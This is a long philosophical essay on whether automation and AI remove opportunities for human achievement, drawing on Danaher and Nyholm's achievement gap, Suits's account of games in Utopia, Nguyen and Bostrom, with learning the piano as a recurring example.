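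MacIntyre used "practice" to mean a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or music. Noughts and crosses is too simple to be a practice, and he regarded bricklaying as a skill within the practice of architecture. Stewart's typing wasn't part of any such activity, so MacIntyre would find no internal goods in it, however hard it was. Phoning an ambulance isn't a practice either, though the people who respond have spent years in one.

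A person who secretly enters an AI-written piece in a composition competition may win the prize, an external good, without learning anything that composers value about composing. Automation cannot give her these internal goods, and it could make them harder for others to acquire. Pianists learn what good phrasing is from teachers and other players, so if too few people keep playing, a beginner may have nobody to learn it from.

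### How automation opens an achievement gap

*Automation, work and the achievement gap*, by John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2020), applies a modified version of Bradford's theory to paid work. They use the term "achievement gap" for a place where automation removes an achievement people could once claim. They consider four variables to decide how great an achievement is.

Achievement depends partly on the value of the output. Winning at Go can be an achievement even if it is neither good nor bad for the world, but a more valuable output makes for a greater achievement. It also depends on the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and not just lucky, so a lottery winner does not achieve her wealth even though she bought the ticket.

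Danaher and Nyholm also count the cost of commitment, which includes time, attention and stress as well as effort. A professional may struggle less during a marathon than a beginner, but she has spent years training. The cost must not be arbitrary, so a pianist does not achieve more by playing in mittens. Great effort is not essential either, since Mozart's operas would be no less of an achievement if he had found them easy to write. The last variable, voluntariness, matters less. Someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon would still have achieved something by finishing it. Danaher and Nyholm offer no formula for combining the variables and recommend judging them together.

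Automation can affect a job in two ways. In total replacement, a machine takes over every task and the worker loses whatever she used to achieve there. In collaborative displacement, machines take over some tasks and people keep others. Danaher and Nyholm describe three kinds of collaboration, using the example of a car factory:

- **Supervisory:** engineers design the car and machines build it.
- **Maintenance:** machines build the car and people repair the machines.
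- **Order-following:** an algorithm designs the car and people build it.

They compare maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform in it. Workers who follow orders lose the creative part of the job, like a warehouse picker who walks a route chosen by an algorithm. Supervisors keep the most, but few people get those jobs, and even supervisors may not be responsible for the results. The programmers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, created and supervised it but did not work out its winning moves.

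Danaher and Nyholm conclude that automation tends to reduce the value of people's own tasks, how much they sacrifice for them and how much they contribute to the result. Automation might also narrow people's choice of jobs, but they give this little weight because people can achieve things they did not freely choose to do. They also consider whether workers might make up for easier tasks with other sacrifices. An Uber driver, for example, no longer has to search for customers but may drive longer hours and work harder to keep up her ratings. They reply that extra hours may be an arbitrary sacrifice if low pay forces them on her, and that hard work on a less valuable task is still a smaller achievement.

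Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses. Employers could emphasise other good things about work, such as friendship and autonomy, or keep a human touch, for example by having people carve designs into machine-made furniture. Workers could take pride in what their team achieves. People could also look for achievement outside work, such as in sport and the arts. Danaher and Nyholm think this last response may be the ultimate solution, but they acknowledge that automation could create achievement gaps there too.

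### Three ways to write a waltz

Suppose three pianists each want a new waltz. The first composes one alone. The second has an AI write twenty drafts, picks one, replaces its middle section and rewrites the left-hand part. The third asks an AI for "a sad waltz in the style of Chopin" and keeps the first result.

| Variable | Composes alone | Edits AI drafts | Only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | A pleasant waltz | Possibly a better waltz | Possibly the best of the three |
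| Causal contribution | Nearly all the music | The choice of draft, the middle section and the left-hand part | A short description |
| Cost of commitment | Three months, after years of training | Two weeks, after years of training | A minute |
| Voluntariness | Her own choice | Her own choice | Her own choice |

The value of the output seems to count towards a person's achievement only so far as she is responsible for it. The lottery winner's fortune doesn't turn buying a ticket into an achievement, however large it is. Similarly, even if the third pianist has the best waltz, very little of its quality is to her credit. It is less plausible that achievement is the sum of the four variables, because a good enough waltz could then make up for her lack of involvement.

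Hurka (2024) helps explain why. He argues that competence and success each have some value, but that an achievement has its full value only when the competence helps explain the success. The third pianist may know a great deal about waltzes, but her knowledge doesn't explain her success if someone who knew nothing would have got an equally good waltz from the same software.

The second pianist is harder to judge because her contribution could vary so much. If she chose the draft for its unusual harmony and wrote a middle section to develop it, her competence explains a good part of the result. If she asked the AI what was wrong with the draft and entered every change it suggested, she was following instructions, although she may have spent just as long at the keyboard. The third pianist would be more like the second if she rejected thirty waltzes for good musical reasons and described precisely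 what she wanted instead. Using AI does not by itself rule out an achievement, because what matters is how much of the waltz depends on decisions the pianist was competent to make.

### Replies to the argument, with and without paid work

Danaher and Nyholm describe achievement gaps as the positive counterpart of responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Daniel Tigard rejects the comparison. In a responsibility gap, blame seems fitting although there is nobody fitting to blame. An achievement gap would therefore have to be a success for which praise seems fitting although nobody deserves it. But someone who learns that a friend's kind birthday message came from an automatic calendar stops thinking that praise is called for, so no mismatch remains. Tigard's argument applies equally to paid and unpaid activities. He is objecting to the label,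 however, and accepts that people may lose opportunities to achieve something.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Lucas Scripter (2024) accepts a weak thesis, that automation removes some achievements from work. The strong thesis is that automation leaves fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not established this, because they have not shown that automation removes more opportunities than it creates.

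Scripter describes two ways automation can create opportunities. Achievement spread occurs when a machine takes over a smaller task and so helps less skilled people succeed at a larger one. If AI helps a rural doctor diagnose cancer as accurately as a specialist, the specialist's skill becomes less distinctive, but many more doctors can save lives. An achievement swap occurs when a machine frees people to attempt something else. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had relieved his profession of difficult calculations and left more time for designing models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable. Scripter also cites bank tellers, who spent more time advising customers once cash machines handed out the money.

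Scripter admits that achievement spread has a limit. He imagines a healer who cures any illness by touching the patient, and then a technology that gives everyone the same power. Neither the healer nor the users would achieve much, because curing people would not be difficult at all. He thinks medical AI is different, at least in the near and medium term, because doctors still have other hard things to do.

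In a post-work world, that defence fails for paid medicine. Spread and swaps at work both depend on employers still needing people for difficult tasks. If machines also give the financial advice, the bank teller has nothing to swap to. The strong thesis would then be true of employment only because there would be so little of it. Swaps could still happen outside employment. An amateur composer who lets software copy out the orchestral parts can spend the evening improving the orchestration.

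Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe what warehouse workers lose. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and meeting a punishing target with a scanner's help may be a greater one by Bradford's standard. He objects to the scanner because it directs the workers and lets managers watch them. He calls this loss of control an autonomy gap, and warns that a manager who mistook it for an achievement gap might respond by giving prizes to the fastest pickers. Most of these autonomy gaps would disappear along with the jobs. A pianist could still create a mild one for herself by obeying a practice app that chose every piece, fingering and tempo, though she could switch it off without risking her income.

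Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther extend the worry from achieving to trying. A person cannot rationally strive for something she knows she has no realistic chance of bringing about. They therefore argue that full automation would also create striving gaps, because people could no longer sensibly aim to contribute valuable results through their jobs. This problem gets worse as paid work disappears. But it affects only some aims. If machines produce better recordings by the thousand, a pianist can't sensibly hope to supply one the world needs, though she can still hope to play a nocturne well herself.

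Danaher argues that people can find excellence, community and status outside paid work, and that automation would give them more time to do so. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) replies that these other sources of meaning are not adequate substitutes for everyone. People form their identities and ambitions over many years. Someone who has accompanied ballet classes for twenty years may not feel that joining an amateur choir makes up for losing that work, even if a newcomer would find the two equally rewarding. Scripter is mainly concerned with the transition, when some people have lost their work and many others have not. His argument is weaker for a child who grows up after the change and never builds her life around a job.

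### Danaher's severance argument

Danaher made a wider claim in his earlier book, *Automation and Utopia* (2019). As Scripter explains, Danaher argued that automation could cut people off from important sources of meaning, above all moral and intellectual achievements. A doctor's effort now helps explain why a patient recovers, and a scientist's effort helps explain why people understand something new. As machines take over these activities, the world may keep improving, perhaps faster, but human effort will explain less and less of the improvement. Danaher thinks people would still have aesthetic pleasures and games. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has a related worry about discovery.

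The argument is strongest where the results matter most. A doctor who insisted on making diagnoses herself when a machine was more accurate would put her patients at risk for the sake of her own achievement. So people would have moral reasons to give up some of the achievements they value most. An amateur pianist has no comparable reason to stop playing, because nobody is worse off if she plays a nocturne less well than a machine could.

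A post-work world would also not completely separate achievement from practical contribution, because helping a frightened child learn to swim would still improve the child's life. People would lose practical contributions like this only in a post-instrumental world.

### Whether a better machine lessens the achievement

Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005. That did not make the mountain any easier to climb on foot, and Bradford has no reason to think less of the people who have climbed it since. Similarly, a pianist whose computer can play a nocturne perfectly uses as much will and reason to play it herself as she would without the computer, provided she does not have it do the difficult part.

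On Danaher and Nyholm's account the answer is less clear, because the value of the output also counts. Suppose a chemist independently discovers a drug a week after a machine has found it. The drug works just as well and was just as hard for her to find, but she has cured nobody who would otherwise have stayed ill. Her achievement is undiminished if "value of the output" means how good the drug is, but mostly lost if it means the difference she made. Danaher and Nyholm do not separate these two meanings, although the effect of a better machine depends largely on which one they intend.

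A machine can take away achievements that consist in being first or best. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to AlphaGo because he could no longer be at the top. Most people who learn an instrument have no such achievement to lose. For most of the past century, amateurs learning a Chopin nocturne have been able to hear Arthur Rubinstein play it better, and few people would say that his recordings made their performances less of an achievement. It is hard to see why being outplayed by a machine should matter more to them than being outplayed by Rubinstein.

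Under Danaher and Nyholm's rule against arbitrary costs, playing in mittens earns no extra credit. Whether the rule also discounts her three months of practice on the nocturne, once a machine can produce the sound without effort, depends on her goal. If she wants to be able to play it, the practice is not arbitrary, because learning the notes is part of that ability, whereas mittens only make playing harder. If she only wanted to hear a nocturne during dinner, the practice would be an arbitrary cost, and she would do better to put on a recording.

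## Whether freely chosen difficulty can replace needed work

A golfer could carry her ball to the hole and drop it in, but she hits it with a club from four hundred metres away, and few people think she is wasting her effort. If people can enjoy an afternoon of difficulties they didn't have to face, perhaps they could fill much of their lives that way once machines do the needed work.

The philosopher Bernard Suits made the most ambitious case that freely chosen difficulty can replace needed work in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in the winter. He could save himself by working, but he would rather die than live as an ant, and he explains why to his disciples, Skepticus and Prudence.

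### The parts of a game

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”*, 2026). His full definition has four parts.

| Part | What it is | Golf | Climbing Everest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal | A result one can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole | The climber is on the summit |
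| Lusory means | The methods the rules allow | Hitting the ball with a club | Going up on foot |
| Constitutive rules | Rules against more efficient methods | No carrying the ball | No helicopter |
| Lusory attitude | Accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | Wanting to play golf | Wanting to climb |

Hurka and Tasioulas explain that a player wins a game only by reaching its prelusory goal in the way the rules specify. A golfer who secretly drops her ball into the hole has reached that goal, and may go home with the prize money, but she hasn't won.

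The lusory attitude explains why a sensible person would accept a worse method. A high-jumper sets up a bar to have something to jump over, whereas a hiker climbs over a fallen tree because it blocks her way to the car park. People also give up efficient methods for reasons unrelated to games. A builder who refuses to use asbestos, a cheap and effective insulator, does so to protect people's lungs. A professional golfer is playing a game even if she does it only for the money, because she accepts the rules in order to play.

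### What people could still do in Utopia

Suits thought that people work in order to make work unnecessary. A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when she must do so to get something better, such as food for the winter, and she tries to make as few of these sacrifices as possible. If she succeeded completely, she would have no reason to work.

Suits uses the name Utopia for a world in which everyone has succeeded. People there get whatever they want by thinking of it, because computers read their minds and machines do the rest. The card-game site Face to Face Games quotes a passage in which symphonic performances are as easy to get as yachts and diamonds. Psychologists have also cured every emotional disturbance. Suits's Grasshopper then considers what people might still do. They couldn't do good deeds, because nobody is in trouble, and they couldn't do research,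 because they already have all the answers. He thinks art would disappear too, since artists draw on hopes and disappointments that nobody in Utopia has, and he expects little to remain of love and friendship.

People would therefore need an activity that takes effort but is worth doing for its own sake. Games fit, because players accept the obstacles so that they can overcome them. The Grasshopper concludes that games make life in Utopia worth living, and that a life of playing them is the ideal existence.

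Suits may have ruled out the alternatives to games too quickly. Archer and Wildman (2019), in *Playing with Art in Suits’ Utopia*, point out that some games involve engaging with works of art, so people who played them would not have given up art. Suits partly grants this, allowing that once games had brought back the joy of victory and the bitterness of defeat, artists would have a subject again, and love and friendship would revive. He also assumes that people with nothing to strive for would be bored, whereas J. S. Russell (2022) argued that they would prefer idleness to games as an ideal.

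The Grasshopper's argument also depends on extreme abundance. His conclusion that only games would be worth doing applies, at most, to a post-instrumental world, where people no longer need to do anything as a means to an end. In a post-work world, people would still fall ill, quarrel and have children to bring up, so good deeds could still be worth doing.

### Carpentry and science as games

Suits imagines John Striver, who grows bored with leisure in Utopia and decides to build a house. He could have one instantly by wishing for it, but he chooses a design that is difficult but within his ability and sets to work with a hammer. Suits also imagines William Seeker, who wants to solve a scientific problem. The computers already hold the solution, but he refuses to look it up, like someone doing a crossword who won't look at the answers.

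Both men are playing games by Suits's definition. Striver's prelusory goal is the finished house. The efficient method would be to wish for it, but he rules that out because he wants to do the carpentry. Bostrom would call Striver's goal an artificial purpose. Suits thinks all the trades could survive as sports in this way, including law, motor mechanics and business administration.

Then the Grasshopper has a vision of how Utopia might end. People like Striver and Seeker come to feel that their lives are worthless unless they are doing something useful. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that scientists need to solve the old problems again. They turn other people against the computers and finally ban them. Utopia ends when everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are necessary work.

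In *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published in full only after his death, Suits suggests that humanity alternates between hardship when goods are scarce and boredom when they are plentiful. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, describes an unpublished fable Suits wrote about the same cycle. The inhabitants of a golden age are so bored that they adopt rules to make their lives harder. Their descendants forget that anybody chose the rules, work for generations to escape the hardship, and become bored in turn.

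Suits offers no evidence that people would behave like this, and plenty of people bake bread at weekends without pretending that they need to. But most weekend bakers also have jobs to do or relatives to look after, while Striver has all the difficulty he could want in building a house that nobody is waiting for. The bakers show that people can enjoy work nobody needs, but not that they could be content if nobody needed anything from them.

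### Whether Utopia has room for games

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits's definition of efficiency makes it impossible for anyone in Utopia to play a game. Suits needed the definition to deal with Smith, a man who takes the long way home. Smith seems to be playing a game, because he has ruled out the shorter route for the sake of the longer walk. Suits replied that a method is inefficient only if it uses more of a limited resource than it has to. If Smith has all evening, the longer walk uses up nothing he is short of, so he isn't playing a game. If he has something else to finish before dark, his time is limited, and Suits agrees that he is playing a game, a race with the sun.

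Erspamer and Ridge put this definition together with two of Suits's other claims:

1. To play a game, a person must adopt a rule that makes her less efficient.
2. She can be inefficient only if some resource is limited.
3. In Utopia no resource is limited.
4. Therefore nobody in Utopia can play a game.

In his later writing, Suits seems to answer this by describing games as machines for producing scarcity, which would let players create the shortages they need. Nobody in Utopia is short of playing cards, for example, but a poker player has to make do with a pack of fifty-two.

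Erspamer and Ridge reply that a method is efficient or inefficient only in relation to a goal. If a golfer's goal is to get her ball into the hole, in Utopia she has unlimited means of doing that, including asking a computer to put it there, so taking six strokes uses up nothing scarce. If her goal is instead to win at golf, strokes are scarce, but the rules don't prevent her from winning more efficiently, because carrying the ball to the hole wouldn't count as winning. The rules therefore impose no inefficiency in relation to either goal.

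They recommend an amendment proposed in 2019 by Hurka, who also thinks difficulty is part of what makes an achievement good. Hurka drops inefficiency from the definition and says players accept the rules because they value the activity for its difficulty. A hole-in-one is hard however many golf balls there are, so people could play golf in Utopia. Smith isn't playing a game if he takes the long way home for a change of scenery, but he might be if he takes it for the challenge. On Hurka's account, a professional who cares only about money is also playing a game, as long as enough other people accept its rules for the sake of the challenge.

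The drawback of Hurka's amendment is that some games are not hard. Hurka can say that roulette is difficult because a player will probably lose, but many children's games are not difficult even in that sense. In *Easy games are still games for Suits* (2023), Micah Tillman argues that Suits never defined games as challenges and could not have done so without ruining his larger project. Hurka can accept this reading because he is trying to improve Suits's concept, not report it. His version is also more useful for judging practice, because people who recommend the piano for its struggle are praising its difficulty, and inefficiency alone would hardly satisfy them.

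Difficulty could disappear in Utopia too. A machine that can deliver golf balls by telepathy could presumably give the golfer a perfect swing, making a hole-in-one easy. She would need a further rule against accepting the swing. Suits similarly suggested that in games that depend on concealment, telepathic players would have to refrain from reading one another's minds.

None of this is a problem in a post-work world. People there still have only so many years to live. A golfer who spends four hours on a round can't spend them on anything else, so she can play golf by Suits's original definition.

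### Games for people unlike us

Yorke raises the separate problem of which games would keep people in Utopia occupied. He distinguishes games by default, such as Striver's carpentry, from games designed as games. Yorke argues that Suits can't have thought games by default would be enough, because Suits urged people to start devising "wonderful games" at once in case Utopia arrived and they had nothing to do.

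Suits never described these games, so Yorke tries to work out what they could not be. Nobody comes to harm in Utopia, which excludes Russian roulette. Snakes and Ladders would soon become dull because players make no decisions, and so would noughts and crosses because anyone can learn to play it perfectly. Yorke thinks that even chess would become dull for people with endless time and complete knowledge. The remaining games would have to be unlike any that people play now, and he doubts that anyone today could invent them, just as a Stone Age game designer would have been little help in inventing Tetris.

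This leaves Suits with a dilemma. If the games of Utopia are like ours, they won't sustain people through an endless life of leisure. If they are very different, we have no idea what they are like, and so no reason to regard playing them as an ideal.

Danaher thinks Yorke is too quick to discard existing games. A player can enjoy a game for years before exhausting it and then take up another, so people need an endless supply of games, but no single game has to last forever. And when a computer solves a game, players don't automatically learn the solution. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer in 2007 that perfect play by both sides at draughts leads to a draw, but people playing draughts still have to work out their own moves.

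Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, answers that we can understand a life built around open games because we already play them and know what they are like. Suits distinguished closed games, which end when somebody reaches a goal such as checkmate, from open games, in which players try to keep the activity going and each move gives the other player something to respond to. Examples of open games are children's cops and robbers and a table-tennis rally that two people keep up for as long as they can.

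Steffen Borge accepts that people can understand the games of Utopia but doubts that these games would capture anyone's imagination. Rust thinks open games could keep even immortal people interested. He suggests that inventing new games might become an open game, one its inventors would never finish.

A table tennis rally is pleasant for ten minutes but hard to imagine as a lifetime's occupation, so Rust's argument depends mostly on the invention of games. But Yorke and Rust are arguing about how to fill an eternity, which is an extraordinarily high standard. A person who stopped needing a wage at thirty would have perhaps sixty years to fill, and no pianist has played all the existing piano music in that time.

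### Playing for the sake of the struggle

People who play for the challenge still have to try to win, even though winning is not their purpose. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls them striving players in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Unlike achievement players, who struggle in order to win, they take on the goal of winning so that they can have the struggle.

Suppose a woman and her husband play the same board game every Sunday and are evenly matched. In a shop, she finds a strategy guide that would let her beat him every time. If she mainly wants to win, she should read it. If she leaves it there but still plays as hard as she can on Sunday, she is a striving player.

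Someone who plays for the struggle has to care about winning during the game, but not much otherwise. Nguyen thinks this is quite ordinary, and he points to what he calls stupid games, in which failing is the fun part. Twister is funny when people fall over, but only if they were trying to stay up. The players must sincerely adopt a goal that they will drop as soon as the game ends.

Nguyen thinks the struggle is often worth having because people can find beauty in their own actions. A climber may find grace in the movement that gets her past an overhang, and a chess player may see that the only move that saves her is also elegant. Game designers shape these experiences by setting players' goals and choosing which abilities they can use. Nguyen therefore considers games an art form whose medium is human agency, as paint is the medium of painting.

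On this account, Striver only has to want the house while he is building it, and he doesn't have to deceive himself about how badly people need houses. That is a more hopeful ending than the one the Grasshopper foresaw, but it is easier to adopt a goal for an evening of Twister than for the years it might take to become a good carpenter.

Nguyen has since warned about goals that people fail to drop. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people who start with subtle values that are hard to put into words, then adopt a simpler version, usually a number, from an institution or a device. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about the steps. A score does little harm in a game because players can forget it afterwards and ask whether they had a good time. People find it much harder to put aside an exam mark or a follower count.

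The same thing can happen to a piano pupil who takes up the instrument because she loves its sound. A few years later, she may be choosing pieces that will earn her a distinction, or playing scales at midnight to protect a three-hundred-day streak on a practice app. Nobody has forced her, but she is no longer choosing difficulties for the reasons she started with. Nguyen's warning is also awkward for Suits. Players keep scores from mattering too much by going back to the rest of their lives, and in Utopia the rest of life would consist largely of other games.

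### Danaher's utopia of games

Danaher thinks people could live well even if automation cut them off from their most important achievements. In *Automation and Utopia* he compares two futures. In the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with technology to remain useful. In the Virtual Utopia, which he prefers, they leave the necessary work to machines and devote themselves to activities in which little is at stake. The name "Virtual" is slightly misleading, because these activities don't have to involve virtual reality and could include a village cricket match.

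Danaher defends this future partly by arguing that what people do in games is real. A chess player actually plans an attack and carries it out, whereas somebody connected to Nozick's experience machine only seems to climb Everest. The player can become skilful, behave generously in defeat and make friends at the club. Danaher also borrows Nozick's political idea that the best society may be one that lets people set up many different communities and move between them, since they disagree about how to live. A world of games could offer that variety, because people could try a way of life and leave it without losing their livelihood.

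How much people would gain from freely chosen difficulty depends on why games are good. Hurka thinks games matter mainly as achievements, Tasioulas thinks their central value is play, and Ridge argues that either can matter more, depending on the game. A woman who trains grimly for ten years to climb a hard route has achieved something valuable if Hurka is right, but if Tasioulas is right, she may have lost most of what made climbing worthwhile when it stopped being play.

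Some critics doubt that games would satisfy the people who had to switch to them. By Scripter's argument, a place in a chess club may not console an accompanist who has lost her ballet classes. Danaher himself sees another danger, that people with no material needs to meet might find new needs and pursue status as relentlessly as they now pursue money. If someone's whole standing in town depended on a tennis ladder, playing in it would be no relief from work.

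Games also cannot reproduce every kind of difficulty that people value. Striver can turn carpentry into a game because nobody is waiting for shelter while he works. A lifeguard can't do that with a rescue. Choosing a slower way to reach a drowning swimmer for the sake of the challenge would be monstrous, and if nobody is drowning, the rescue is only a drill. So Danaher can promise people courage and skill in a world of games, but not the experience of being needed in an emergency. Suits's Strivers missed a milder form of that experience.

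### Whether learning the piano is a game

Suits did not think that playing an instrument was a game. Early in *The Grasshopper*, the disciples list playing the trombone, playing chess and collecting stamps as examples of play, meaning things people do for their own sake. Chess is also a game, but playing the trombone isn't. Yorke describes a later article in which Suits separated games from performances such as diving and gymnastics. Performers rehearse and need judges, while players of games practise and need referees. By that test, a piano competition is more like a diving final than a tennis match.

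By his definition, most pianists are not playing a game either. Suppose a woman is learning a nocturne. If she only wanted to hear it, practice would be a very inefficient method, and she would be playing a game if she avoided recordings for the sake of the challenge. But few people learn the piano that way. They listen to recordings whenever they like and also want to be able to play. If her goal is to play the nocturne herself, she has not rejected a more efficient method, because even in a post-work world practice is the only one. She freely chose the goal, but not the difficulty, which is part of learning the piano.

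Offering someone an easier method can show whether she values the difficulty itself. If a teacher shows a pianist a fingering that makes the hardest run comfortable and sounds just as good, she will almost certainly accept it with relief, because she mostly just puts up with the difficulty. A climber who has decided to do without bottled oxygen will not be relieved if somebody hands her a cylinder, since the difficulty is part of the point of her climb.

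Some pianists do care about the struggle. A pianist who loses interest in a piece once she has mastered it and looks for a harder one is a striving player in Nguyen's sense. Musicians also put games into their practice. A pupil who has to play a line five times in a row without a mistake, starting over whenever she slips, has accepted a rule that makes the exercise harder to finish. Two pianists improvising together are doing something very like an open game, since each responds to the other's phrases and both are trying to keep the music going.

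The case for learning the piano therefore depends less on Suits's argument than the case for golf does. Someone who doubts that invented obstacles can sustain people could still think a nocturne worth learning in a post-work world, because she would have to overcome real obstacles to gain an ability she wants.

In a post-instrumental world, practising the piano would become a game, because the pianist, like William Seeker, would be working towards something she could have had at once. A pianist who enjoyed the struggle might well practise anyway, but one who only wanted to play a nocturne would have no reason not to acquire the skill at once.

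## The case that automation removes the need for skill

A pianist who would gladly wake up able to play a nocturne puts up with practice only for the result. Many people feel that way about most of the skills they have learned, and they can reasonably ask why anyone should keep practicing once a machine does the work. They can accept that practice works and that mastery feels good, and still argue that people can do without most of it.

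### Skills that people have already dropped

William Shanks, who lived in a coal-mining town in County Durham, was among the finest calculators in Victorian England. He began working out π in 1850 and returned to it at intervals for more than twenty years, according to American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014). He relied on Machin's formula:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

To find the arctangent of a fraction x, Shanks added up the series x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 and so on. For 1/5 alone, he needed about 500 terms, each to more than 700 decimal places, even though each term is less than a twenty-fifth of the one before. By 1873 he had reached 707 places, but only the first 527 were correct, according to MacTutor's *William Shanks*. D. F. Ferguson found the mistake in 1944, about sixty years after Shanks died, according to Maths Careers.

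Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, adds in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025) that Shanks spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the prime numbers up to 110,000, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could make such a table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but, like most people, doesn't grieve for calculation by hand.

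People have long worried about losing skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers his invention of writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and so look wise without being wise. He was probably right about memory, since few people now can recite a long poem, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back.

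Thamus's complaint about false wisdom has held up better. The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot learned less than their classmates and didn't notice that they had. Readers avoided the false wisdom Thamus predicted partly because schools kept teaching them to understand what they read.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that AI may make a task unnecessary, that it may make a skill less worth teaching, and that it may make the process of learning the skill unnecessary. Calculating Shanks's digits is a clear example of the first. A school essay on the causes of the First World War is different because nobody ever needed the essay itself. The pupil writes it to learn how to weigh evidence, and she doesn't learn that if a chatbot writes it.

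Earlier machines also left people something harder to do. People who gave up long multiplication, for example, could become better at algebra. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people. If so, the history of calculation is a poor guide to what happens next. Even so, given that history, the burden is on people who want to keep a particular skill to explain what it is for.

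### The hours that practice takes

A woman who practises the piano for an hour a day for ten years spends about 3,650 hours on it, or seven and a half months of her life at sixteen waking hours a day. She could have spent that time with friends, looking at paintings or doing nothing in particular. If she mainly wanted to hear the music, she could have listened to a recording without spending those months practising.

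Some people also defend rest. Hyman Rosen commented on Lederman's essay that he had been retired for over four years, spent his time on films, video games, books and social media, and was happy without looking for meaning in any of it. He is a better example for the sceptics than Luo Huazhang, whom Lederman describes as a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him any time for himself. Luo's 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" resonated with overworked young people across China, but his own lying flat included cycling to Tibet and reading philosophy, so he was rejecting factory work rather than difficulty.

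The objection about time is strongest today, when a parent with a job may have one free hour in the evening. Someone who stopped working forty hours a week would free up the pianist's 3,650 hours in about two years. She would then give up little by practising, and if she played duets she could spend that time with her friends. She still couldn't learn everything, and an hour spent on scales she hates, for a result she doesn't want, would be wasted however much time she had. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against forcing people to practise than against letting them.

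### Whether people are making a virtue of necessity

Until now nearly everyone has had to work hard to live, so it would be comforting to believe that hard work is good for us. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check beliefs like this for status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is how things already are. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. If the students had simply chosen what they liked better, about half should have swapped, but around 90 per cent kept what they had. Similarly, about 60 per cent of Californian electricity customers with a reliable supply preferred their existing combination of reliability and price, as did 58 per cent of those with a much less reliable supply.

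Bostrom and Ord wrote their test for people who oppose raising human intelligence, but it works for other quantities. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is better than any nearby amount. Most amounts are not better than all those near them, so without an explanation they suspect bias.

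Anyone who thinks people would be worse off if life became easier, but who wouldn't make it harder, is claiming that life now contains about the right amount of difficulty. Yet that amount has fallen enormously within living memory. Lederman's Italian in-laws come from a village where people born in 1910 did their laundry in public fountains. Some of them miss the gossip, but nobody proposes to get rid of the washing machines.

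She has a partial answer, because people do add difficulty when life has too little. Office workers whose jobs involve no lifting pay to lift weights at a gym, and plenty of them take up the piano. But they choose these difficulties and can drop them. Almost nobody adds a necessity, such as having to carry water home to drink. The test is therefore much more awkward for people who praise toil than for people who recommend practice.

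Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify keeping things as they are. Evolution may have adapted us to a certain level of an activity, which is a fair reason to keep exercising, though not to keep doing laundry by hand. A change may also be risky, but they reply that it could bring unexpected gains as well as losses. Finally, the transition may do too much harm, as when a ballet accompanist loses the work around which she has built her life. They think people tend to exaggerate such harm, which occurs only once, while the benefits last.

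"The Reversal Test", by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, offers a second test for people who worry about the transition, which can be adapted to the piano. Suppose a mild illness halves the speed at which everybody learns, so that a nocturne that used to take a year takes two. Doctors find a safe treatment that permanently doubles the speed of learning, and the nocturne takes a year again. Then the illness disappears, and the nocturne takes six months. It would be absurd to bring back the illness to restore the proper amount of struggle, so it is hard to see what would have been wrong with giving people the treatment before the illness.

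One could repeat this argument for faster and faster learning, until the nocturne takes only a morning to learn. But Bostrom and Ord say that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since there is more room for the best amount to lie between the current one and the proposed one. So a person can consistently welcome learning twice as fast and still not want to learn everything overnight.

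### When machines supply the ability as well

In a post-work world, a beginner can answer all these objections by saying that she wants to be able to play and that practice is the only way. That answer fails in the post-instrumental world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, where anybody could have the ability without the practice. Practice would still build abilities there, but people would have no more reason to study or go to the gym than Shanks's successors have to calculate π by hand.

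Even the skill of raising children might become unnecessary. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is more responsive than any parent and flawed only in ways that are good for the child. "D.I.Y. parenting", as he calls it, would then always do some harm. Lederman says more bluntly that a father who will snap at his child when the robot would not is being selfish if he insists on caring for the child himself.

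Bostrom himself thinks relationships are one of the more likely exceptions. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he told Johnathan Bi that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose the value of continuing that particular relationship, even if nobody could tell the difference. Lederman adds that the need for a nappy change is small compared with the need to cure a fatal disease, so the value of looking after one another may outweigh doing it a little worse. These replies apply more to parents than to students, because nobody thinks learning French counts only if a child's own mother teaches it.

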